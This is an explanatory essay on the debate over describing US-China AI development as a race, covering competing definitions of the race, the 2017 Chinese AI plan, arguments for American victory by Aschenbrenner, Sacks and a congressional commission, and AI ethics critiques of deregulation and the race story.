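# Race or cooperation: the dispute over how to describe AI development in the United States and China

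## What people mean by an AI race, and who disputes it

"AI race" is the usual name for the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). American officials of both parties use the phrase, as do many technology executives and journalists, and most of them mean a contest that one country will win and the other will lose. This account is called the race narrative. Its critics include campaigners against discrimination and surveillance, researchers who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, specialists on China, and the Chinese government. They object for different reasons, and some disagree with each other almost as sharply as they do with people who want their country to win.

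### Three contests under one word

In ordinary speech, a race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins. The space race had something like that in the Moon landing. The Trump administration compared AI competition to the space race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), respond that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. The strength of this objection depends on which contest one has in mind, because people use the word "race" for at least three.

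One contest is military, an arms race in which each side arms because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914 and the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, spoke in these terms when he ordered AI into a range of military systems on the ground that "speed wins". Arms races have no natural end, because each side can keep building for as long as it can pay, and a lead lasts only until the rival copies the weapon. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a battleship. For that reason, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted many AI arms races at once, with armed groups as well as states taking part and no clear line between civilian and military uses.

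Countries and companies also compete for economic and technological leadership in markets, talent, chips and influence over technical standards. The Action Plan emphasizes this contest, claiming that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards. Part of the contest is an adoption race to spread one's AI products widely, and a country can do well in that without having the most capable system. Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can win the contest for good, because customers switch easily between AI models and know-how leaks through published papers, poached staff and copying. They note that the American company OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced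 chipmaking machines, where the advantage rests on factories and hands-on manufacturing knowledge. This is a significant concession, because AI runs on chips made with such machines.

The remaining contest is to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. (Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "superintelligence" for AI in general.) This race could conceivably have a finish line, because AI systems that do AI research could build better successors, which could build better ones still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such an "intelligence explosion" might carry one state far ahead of the rest very quickly. A lead so large that its holder could lastingly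 dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. The prospect has influenced official opinion. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

Experts disagree about whether the winner of an AI race would gain a lasting advantage. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip holds that AI is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns as hardware and electricity eventually limit progress, so a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. Rendall and his co-authors report a similar disagreement over nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures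 would defeat even a superintelligent attacker.

People who speak of "the race" seldom say which of these they mean. President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" would fit any of them. This vagueness means that people can use an argument for haste that has some force for superintelligence to support a much more ordinary cause. Technology lobbyists, for example, cited the race with China to support a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

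### Why the description matters

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some facts, causes and remedies stand out more than others. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city. The statistics were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it. Those who read the beast version were more inclined to propose catching and jailing criminals, while those who read the virus version were more inclined to propose fighting poverty and improving schools. When asked what had influenced them, the students pointed to the statistics.

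Other psychologists contest the finding. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement, but the metaphor made no difference. The original researchers then repeated their own studies and, in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported the same result as before. The evidence is too mixed to assume that the word "race" alone changes a reader's mind.

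The word "race" matters mainly because of how officials use it. In a race, speed is a merit and anything that slows development looks like a handicap. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, followed this reasoning in May 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and to spare AI developers European-style regulation. Someone who described AI as a product, like a medicine or a car, would start from different questions, such as who tests it and who pays when it fails. Talk of a race also focuses attention on two countries. A 2026 essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge criticizes Western officials for arguing about which superpower leads while overlooking what most of the world's governments are doing about AI. Changing the word may not help much. *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 survey of the scholarship, notes that some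 scholars prefer "AI competition" to "AI arms race" but end up with much the same analysis.

Some critics argue that talk of an AI race helps to cause one. International relations scholars use the term security dilemma for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a fight. A US government commission argued in 2021 that America could not give up autonomous weapons alone while its enemies kept theirs. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on cooperation in AI governance, treats this as a classic case, because every other country can reason the same way. Arbel and Tokson think race talk produces the dilemma it claims to describe, since each government takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Verity Harding, who directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge and was DeepMind's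 first global head of policy, makes the same argument in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, calling the frame "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Supporting this claim would take evidence that American language has changed Chinese behaviour, or the reverse.

### The Chinese plan of 2017 and the American alarm

The current story of an AI race dates from 2017. On 20 July that year, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, have some world-leading AI by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

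Parts of the plan can be read as describing a race. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims to build a "first-mover advantage" and strengthen national defence. But it also acknowledges that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Much of the plan is about ageing, health care, pollution and industrial upgrading, and it calls for the first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025. Its targets for 2030 cover AI research, industry and use, along with rules to govern them.

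The Chinese government was also joining a trend already under way. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a commentary by the plan's translators, described AI as already fashionable in China, with flashy conferences and advertisements in the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI.

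Americans mostly remembered the 2030 date in the Chinese plan. Weeks after the plan appeared, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and commentators began to quote his remark alongside the plan. In October 2018 the journalist Nicholas Thompson and the political scientist Ian Bremmer warned in *Wired* of an "AI cold war", which they traced to the plan. By early 2019 the Pentagon had its own AI strategy.

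### An early statement of the dispute

Academic objections came almost as fast as the alarm. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, was one of the first. They finished it in November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan, and it shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. They accepted that competition was real, since companies were fighting over a small pool of researchers and China had announced its goals. But they argued that the word "race" covers several dangers, and they examined each in turn.

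Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who believe that the winner takes everything see little use in slow deliberation or in talking to the other side, and their talk may start a real race. A real race does harm even if nobody wins, because competitors have reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and because the rivalry may end in conflict. Victory would also be dangerous, since it would concentrate great power in the winner's hands. Separating these dangers is useful because evidence about one does not settle the others. If it turned out that China was not racing toward AGI, for instance, the harm from the rhetoric would remain and would be harder to excuse.

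They proposed describing AI as a shared priority for the global good instead of a race, and stressing the cooperation that countries will need as they build AI into systems where failures can kill people. But neither description gives a government that fears its rival much reason to adopt it.

Others soon took up the argument. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wrote in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019, *AGI*) divided the supposed single race into many, including competition for researchers and emerging markets, and competition in business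 uses and military applications. He acknowledged that some of this competition drives innovation.

### The camps

The Trump administration, leading members of both parties in Congress and much of the American technology industry want the United States to win the AI race. They expect the leading country to set the rules and hold the military advantage, and they fear a world that runs on Chinese AI more than they fear the risks of moving too fast. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

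AI ethics advocates are researchers and campaigners concerned mainly with accountability, discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power. A typical complaint is that a government in a hurry may sidestep ethical rules, or value them only as a means of getting ahead. The London institute Chatham House (2023) has made this complaint.

AI safety researchers worry mainly about loss of control over advanced AI and about catastrophic misuse. Many think a race could end with every competitor losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is a mistake even for a country that considers only its own interests, because it is more dangerous than its supporters think and less certain to bring a decisive advantage.

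Some people want the United States to lead in AI and also to agree with China on a joint slowdown. They support US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and hope to use the time and bargaining power that a lead brings to reach that agreement.

Chinese officials and scholars generally describe AI as a field for international cooperation, and Beijing has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Sceptics in Washington can cite the 2017 plan as evidence against this description.

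Many people belong to more than one camp. Arbel and Tokson reject the race but still think an American lead is worth having. A safety researcher may support export controls, and an ethics advocate may fear autonomous weapons as much as an arms-control specialist does. "Race critics" is therefore a loose label for everyone who rejects the race narrative or the policy of racing, whatever their reasons, and some of these people disagree with each other. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, argues that talk of human extinction draws attention and regulation away from people whom AI is harming now, a criticism that applies to safety researchers as much as to governments.

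Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for hurrying is stronger if China is racing toward superintelligence, but Rendall and his co-authors think that it "does not yet appear bent" on doing so. If the race story has little effect on policy or public opinion, its critics are disputing only a choice of words. The camps also disagree about whether rivals can restrain themselves at all, and both cite precedents in nuclear arms control and climate diplomacy. A columnist writing from Beijing in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) noted that scientists and officials keep naming the same shared risks, but fierce competition resumes "the moment the panels end".

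Even governments that wanted an agreement would need a way to verify that the other side was keeping it, and AI is harder to count than missiles. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI. One of the substitutes it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

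## The case that the United States must win

The essays, speeches and official plans of people who want the United States to win the AI race share four premises, and anyone who accepts all four has a strong reason to hurry. The first is that AI will determine which countries hold military and economic power. The second is that a country that gets far enough ahead can keep its lead or use it to lock in its position. The third is that an authoritarian winner would be much worse for the world than a democratic one. The fourth is that nobody could force a rival to keep a promise to hold back, so a country that slowed down alone would give its lead away.

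People who argue that the United States must win disagree about what winning means. Some think the winner will be the country that first builds AGI, and others think it will be the country whose chips, models and software everyone else uses. So the two camps give opposite advice on selling advanced chips to China.

### First to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the AGI version of this case in Situational Awareness, a widely read online essay published in June 2024. He expected an intelligence explosion to produce billions of automated scientists, which would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He wrote that China had not yet made a serious attempt at AGI, but he expected the Communist Party to start one once AI began to automate software engineering and its economic value became obvious. He wanted the United States to guard its AI laboratories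 against spies, build its computing clusters at home, and have AI companies work with the military and intelligence agencies.

That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The programme would offer multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts the most urgent defence orders ahead of a supplier's other work. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry.

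The commissioners offered little evidence that China was trying to do the same. In their summary of findings on AI, they described Chinese work on AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles and decision-making. They credited the United States with a lead in chips, computing power and models, and mentioned no Chinese AGI programme. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". Kuiken answered that Washington should expect China to surprise it and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. He said this just after DeepSeek's reasoning model had surprised Washington. But the same reasoning would support a crash programme in any field where a rival might be hiding something.

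### A world that runs on American technology

Most senior officials in the Trump administration who work on AI hold the other version. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race story. In September 2025 he told a Washington conference that winning comes down to market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

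The White House set out the administration's strategy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its domestic proposals are based on the view that slow adoption, especially in large organizations and health care, holds AI back more than a shortage of good models. The plan directs officials to repeal rules that hinder AI, steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome regulation, and review the previous administration's consumer-protection investigations of AI companies. It also calls for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and for government tests of the most capable models for cyberattack and weapons risks.

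Abroad, the plan has two conflicting aims. One is to export the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance, because countries that Americans fail to supply will turn to China. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) promised loans and guarantees for such packages. The other aim is to deny adversaries advanced computing power through location checks on chips, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and pressure on allies to adopt American restrictions. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), the export drive broke with the approach of the Biden administration, which had relied mainly on restricting chip sales.

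David Sacks, a technology investor who signed the plan as Trump's special adviser on AI, has given the clearest definition of victory. At a 2025 panel in Pittsburgh, covered in the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, he said that America would have won if its companies held about 80% of the market in five years, and that something would have gone very wrong if the Chinese company Huawei held that share.

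In 2026 senior officials stated the case more bluntly. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and that America was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, his statement rules out Britain and the European Union as well as China, which goes further than worry about dictatorship would justify.

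### What would count as winning

In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, divides the race into five. In the first four, countries compete to build the most capable models, spread AI through their own economies, get other countries to use their systems, and bring AI into government and the military. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which he thinks everyone should avoid. Kahl supports vigorous competition, but he says Washington has agreed to compete without agreeing on an end state. A few analysts hope to contain China until its government collapses, as the Soviet Union's did, which he considers infeasible and probably reckless.

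A race to AGI has a finish line in principle, but people disagree about where it is. The commissioners' definition requires systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many people would call superintelligence. Under a looser definition, a country might reach AGI without anyone noticing, or without gaining much.

Sacks's line is easier to measure. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported remarks in which he applied the 80% test to the world's computing power. Kahl estimated in November 2025 that about 75% of high-end AI computing was in the United States or controlled by American cloud companies, against 15% for China. By that measure the United States had nearly won already, though it would still have had to defend its share the following year.

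### Whether to sell chips to China

People who expect AGI soon see powerful chips in Chinese data centres as computing power for China's attempt to build it. Aschenbrenner called the American controls on chip exports "incredibly prescient", and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants them tighter. The American lead is widest in chips. Kahl estimated that China was months behind in models but years behind in chips, with its best domestically made chips 60 to 70% as good as those Nvidia, the leading American designer, was making in 2022.

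Nvidia, which would gain from selling chips to China, says that export controls are misguided and that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to build its own. Krishnan argues that every Nvidia sale slows Huawei's progress by taking revenue from it, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Chip sales to Chinese companies help the United States if the race is measured by market share, but Aschenbrenner would count them as gains for China.

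Much of the dispute therefore depends on how soon AGI arrives. If it is a year or two away, the computing power China gains now matters more than Huawei's income. If it is decades away, an independent Chinese chip industry may be the greater danger, and selling American chips to China could delay it. Sacks takes a middle position, saying America should keep its advanced chips from adversaries but must also care about market share. The administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200, a highly capable chip, to China under certain conditions.

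Beijing has complicated the case for selling American chips to China. In September 2025 it told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Axios suggested that Chinese leaders might have accepted Krishnan's reasoning and wanted the money to go to Huawei. If so, American sellers cannot count on Chinese companies to stay dependent on their chips, because Beijing can order an end to that dependence.

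### AI as the source of power

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that AI will decide military power is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, while the American-led coalition had weapons and sensors 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or of months if progress were fast enough, could give as large a military advantage as the coalition had.

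Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, perhaps by using mouse-sized drones to sabotage the missiles. A writer for West Point's Modern War Institute thinks it could produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon expects countermeasures to preserve each side's deterrent. He worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands and weaken social cohesion. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and turned out to be real.

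No one can test whether superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. But Aschenbrenner's scenario requires nearly all of China's nuclear forces to fail at once, and a few surviving warheads may be enough for deterrence. If Fearon is right, the country that reached superintelligence first would be richer and better armed, but it could not safely dictate terms to a nuclear power that came second.

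Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, gives a reason to develop AI quickly that does not depend on gaining a decisive lead. She thinks the greatest danger is in the long period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and may misjudge them. Faster development would shorten that period.

The adoption version needs a more modest premise. Sacks says that America must win "to remain the leading economic and military power", in a statement that the law firm Katten reproduced. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security* (2026) and concluded that AI will change the balance of power through its effects on deterrence, states' resources and their ability to understand events. This is much easier to believe than the idea of a disarming strike on China's missiles. But it is a weaker reason for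 emergency measures, because it puts AI in the same class as other technologies that make countries strong.

### Keeping a lead

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead. He wrote that China could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal what it lacked, because security at American laboratories was so poor that infiltrating them was "trivial". He feared that laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

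Some analysts doubt that stolen secrets would be enough, since much of the skill in training large models comes from practice. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese engineers already have this skill, and that the missing ideas could be explained in a one-hour call. If he is right, the threat is more serious, but a lasting lead is also less plausible, because a government would have to keep such short secrets from a determined intelligence service for years. Some analysts whom Rendall and his co-authors cite think that espionage would make any advantage brief. Defenders can reply that this is a reason to improve security, and that chip factories can't be stolen in the same way.

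Sacks has changed his emphasis. In August 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased that five large American companies were competing at the frontier and that no single model had pulled away, which made a runaway winner look far-fetched. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat leading American systems on several benchmarks and came first in an online ranking of coding ability. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks called this concerning, said America was in danger of losing, and argued for light regulation. But if strong competitors can always catch up, no country should expect to win or lose permanently.

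Kimi K3 was good evidence that an American lead in models can disappear, at least on some tasks. It is weaker evidence about the effects of regulation, because American companies had worked for 18 months under an administration that favoured free markets in AI. Sacks blames the states, and in January 2026 he told an interviewer that 1,200 different state AI laws could make America lose the race, as Fortune (2026) reported.

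### An authoritarian winner

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who were willing to obey, and some fell when those people refused. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could end this dependence. A ruler with robotic police and near-perfect lie detection could identify every dissenter and would not have to fear a coup, so the regime might last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right and therefore prefers political systems that can experiment and correct their mistakes, so his argument does not rest on the superiority of American values.

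When asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". Kahl worries that if Chinese models ran the digital services through which people increasingly see the world, they could bring the Communist Party's censorship and propaganda with them.

Obedient machines would remove, in any country, the check on power provided by officials who can refuse an unlawful order. Rendall and his co-authors point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitutional design of America's founders, but that design also relies on such officials. Defenders of the race need only claim that a democracy with courts and elections is more likely than the Communist Party to use such power well. That claim is reasonable, but it gets weaker as the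 winner's government escapes outside control.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty between the two governments "fanciful". When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AGI, he argues, a few months of secret work could bring total victory, and each side would expect the other to try it. He compares such a treaty to the naval limits between the world wars, which he thinks made matters less stable.

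He instead wants the United States to have a lead of about two years. It could use part of that lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country only two months ahead could not do this without losing its lead. Once American victory was certain, the United States would offer to leave China's government alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted limits on dangerous AI.

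Rendall and his co-authors find it unclear how this would work. China would have to watch itself lose without attacking, and the United States would then have to intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable harm. Washington would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" at the start, but he thinks a close race would be even more dangerous. He distrusts a treaty because the fear of permanent defeat would tempt governments to break it. The same fear would also tempt a losing government to sabotage the leader.

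Supporters of the adoption version worry about a more ordinary kind of one-sided restraint. After DeepSeek's success, Sacks said that Biden had held back American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same.

### If the United States were overtaken

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and his co-authors stress that it might not be the United States. For anyone who believes that the winner takes everything, that possibility makes the race extremely dangerous to start. Aschenbrenner himself devotes much of his essay to arguing that China could catch up.

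Whether racing is still wise depends on what China would do if the United States held back. If China would pursue superintelligence anyway, slowing down would only make an American defeat more likely, but if it would do so mainly in response, an American crash programme could create the competitor it was meant to beat. Aschenbrenner plans for an all-out Chinese effort. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he worried less about a lack of regulation than about Americans being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

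If the race is over adoption, losing would be painful but probably reversible. The commissioners describe a similar loss in batteries, where China leads at every stage of the supply chain and American carmakers depend on Chinese suppliers. They treat this as a threat to American industry and possibly to the power grid, but they do not ask Congress for a Manhattan Project to build batteries.

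## The AI ethics case against the race story

People who want the United States to win the AI race argue mostly about China, while AI ethics advocates pay more attention to the race story's effects at home. Anyone in the United States who proposes a rule for AI companies has to answer the charge of helping Beijing. Some advocates say the story protects companies, and others say it makes the country less safe or revives old prejudice against Asians. Military analysts add that the phrase "AI arms race" misdescribes the technology. These complaints are independent of each other, and some are better supported than others.

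### How the story protects companies

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, compiled a timeline of public statements called *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. It begins in November 2017, when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Schmidt later chaired a government commission on AI and national security, and when it closed in 2021, he and its director set up a private organization with the same aims. The institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that this is how an occasional talking point became a settled position, which companies then used in debates about antitrust, privacy and public spending.

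In the antitrust version of the race story, large American companies are national assets, so breaking them up would help China. A press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included this argument in case anyone suggested breaking up Facebook. The institute replies that President Biden took the opposite view in his 2021 order on competition, which called for answering foreign monopolies with more competition at home. It adds that China was getting tougher on its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because some analysts think Beijing used antitrust law to steer those companies toward its own goals, which need not have weakened China.

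On privacy, business lobbyists said that a federal data law would handicap American companies against Chinese rivals who could use personal data freely. The institute's researchers accept that the Chinese state spies on its citizens, but point out that China has a growing body of law limiting how companies use personal data. They also note that American proposals to stop Chinese data collection would not restrict the vast amounts that Google, Facebook and Amazon collect. Chinese state surveillance is therefore a poor argument against an American privacy law.

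A less familiar argument concerns public spending. Schmidt's commission itself warned that a few companies were absorbing the talent and computing power that smaller firms and universities needed. One planned remedy was the National AI Research Resource, a public pool of data and computing for researchers. But its designers expected to rely on partnerships with industry, so the institute predicted that the government would end up renting the equipment from the companies whose dominance had caused the problem.

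In 2025 researchers at the AI Now Institute described a second phase, "AI arms race 2.0". Companies had once used the rivalry with China mainly to resist rules, but now it also brought them investment, subsidies and government help with building data centres. The researchers said this support began under Biden and that Trump had kept it while dropping most of the conditions. They called the new phase a "double-edged sword" because Nvidia and the software company Oracle had lost a large market to export controls, which officials justify by the same rivalry.

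That complicates the institute's case. If the race story were only a device for enriching technology companies, the government would hardly use it to stop the leading American chip designer from selling chips. A claim that serves someone's interest may also be true. Drug companies profit when people believe that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. Concern about China extends well beyond the industry, to former Pentagon officials such as Colin Kahl and to senators of both parties. Officials without ties to the industry are harder to find in the Trump administration, where David Sacks, a technology investor, and Michael Kratsios, who came from the AI company Scale AI, shaped AI policy.

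The institute's evidence shows that companies have repeatedly cited a threat from China without demonstrating that a particular rule would slow American AI, or that China would gain if it did. The evidence does little to settle whether China is a threat. A legislator who is worried about China has as much reason as an ethics advocate to ask companies to demonstrate these effects.

### Whether dropping rules makes a country safer

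In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win first and make rules later, because every extra month of speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than lightly governed AI takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

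Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index on how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Like Arbel and Tokson, Abiri points to leaks of know-how, and he adds that the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly.

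The MMLU figure probably exaggerates the convergence, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. A more serious problem is that all these numbers come from a period of ordinary progress, while Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depends on an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months might be decisive. Abiri accepts that a short lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage, but benchmark scores from 2024 cannot show whether it would.

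Abiri's case that rules need not slow companies down relies mostly on evidence from other industries. American regulators' median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, as Congress and the regulators introduced fixed deadlines and faster routes to approval. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40% faster than others. In response to fears of European-style rules, Abiri cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

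The drug figures show that a well-run regulator is faster than a slow one, but not that it is faster than no regulator. The British start-ups had applied for a place in the scheme, so they may already have been stronger companies. One survey that Abiri offers as early evidence about AI regulation asked investors about digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. He acknowledges that bad rules do harm and estimates that the banking reforms Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

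China's own experience is more relevant. Regulators there delayed the release of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, a report from the security intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that Chinese regulation probably slows any team releasing a product to the public. Yet Chinese developers closed most of the gap with American developers while working under those rules. Some rules do slow developers, but a delay of that size did not decide the contest.

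The remaining assumption is that being first makes a country more secure overall. Abiri tests it over three periods taken from the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In the near term the danger is deception that is easy to produce. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri's three defences are labels that record where a file came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show people, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. A government that rejects regulation on principle gives up all three. AI companies voluntarily promised to label synthetic content, but Abiri finds that few did so consistently.

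Abiri expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build in the next few years. He wants models tested before release and orders for synthetic DNA checked, and both safeguards need enforcement. He expects AGI to come later, with the main danger being that people lose control of the systems they have built.

Abiri also answers three arguments for racing to AGI. The first is that democracies must get there first. He replies that an authoritarian government could steal a poorly guarded system instead of building its own. The second is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Abiri points to biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments, then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on containment rules under which the research continued safely for decades. The third is that the leader will pull further ahead while laggards benefit from safety research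 they didn't do. He replies that early regulation brought lasting advantages in other fields, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention. But that treaty binds nearly every country, so it supports international agreement much better than it supports one country regulating alone.

The same problem affects the whole article. If capabilities spread within months, a dangerous model built under loose rules in one country will soon be available in others, however strict their laws are. Domestic rules can still do a lot to limit deception, because platforms can label a fake video wherever it was made. They can do much less about a foreign model that helps someone design a pathogen, although checks on DNA orders would catch some attempts. Amodei, whose timetable Abiri borrows, told the same Senate hearing that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. Abiri's own answer is coordination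 between governments, which requires China's cooperation as much as a treaty would.

### Old fears about Asia

Another objection concerns how the race story portrays Chinese people. "Yellow Peril" is an old name for the Western fear of invasion or domination by people from East Asia. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024), Kerry McInerney, a researcher on AI and race, argues that talk of an AI race gives that fear a technological form.

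She collected her material in 2022 and 2023 while working on the AI Now Institute's timeline. Google sent her daily alerts for eight search phrases, among them "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition". She skimmed the headlines, picked out relevant articles, mainly from American media, and read them closely for their assumptions about race. She did not count how often each theme appeared, and she did not study Chinese politics or the private beliefs of the people she quoted.

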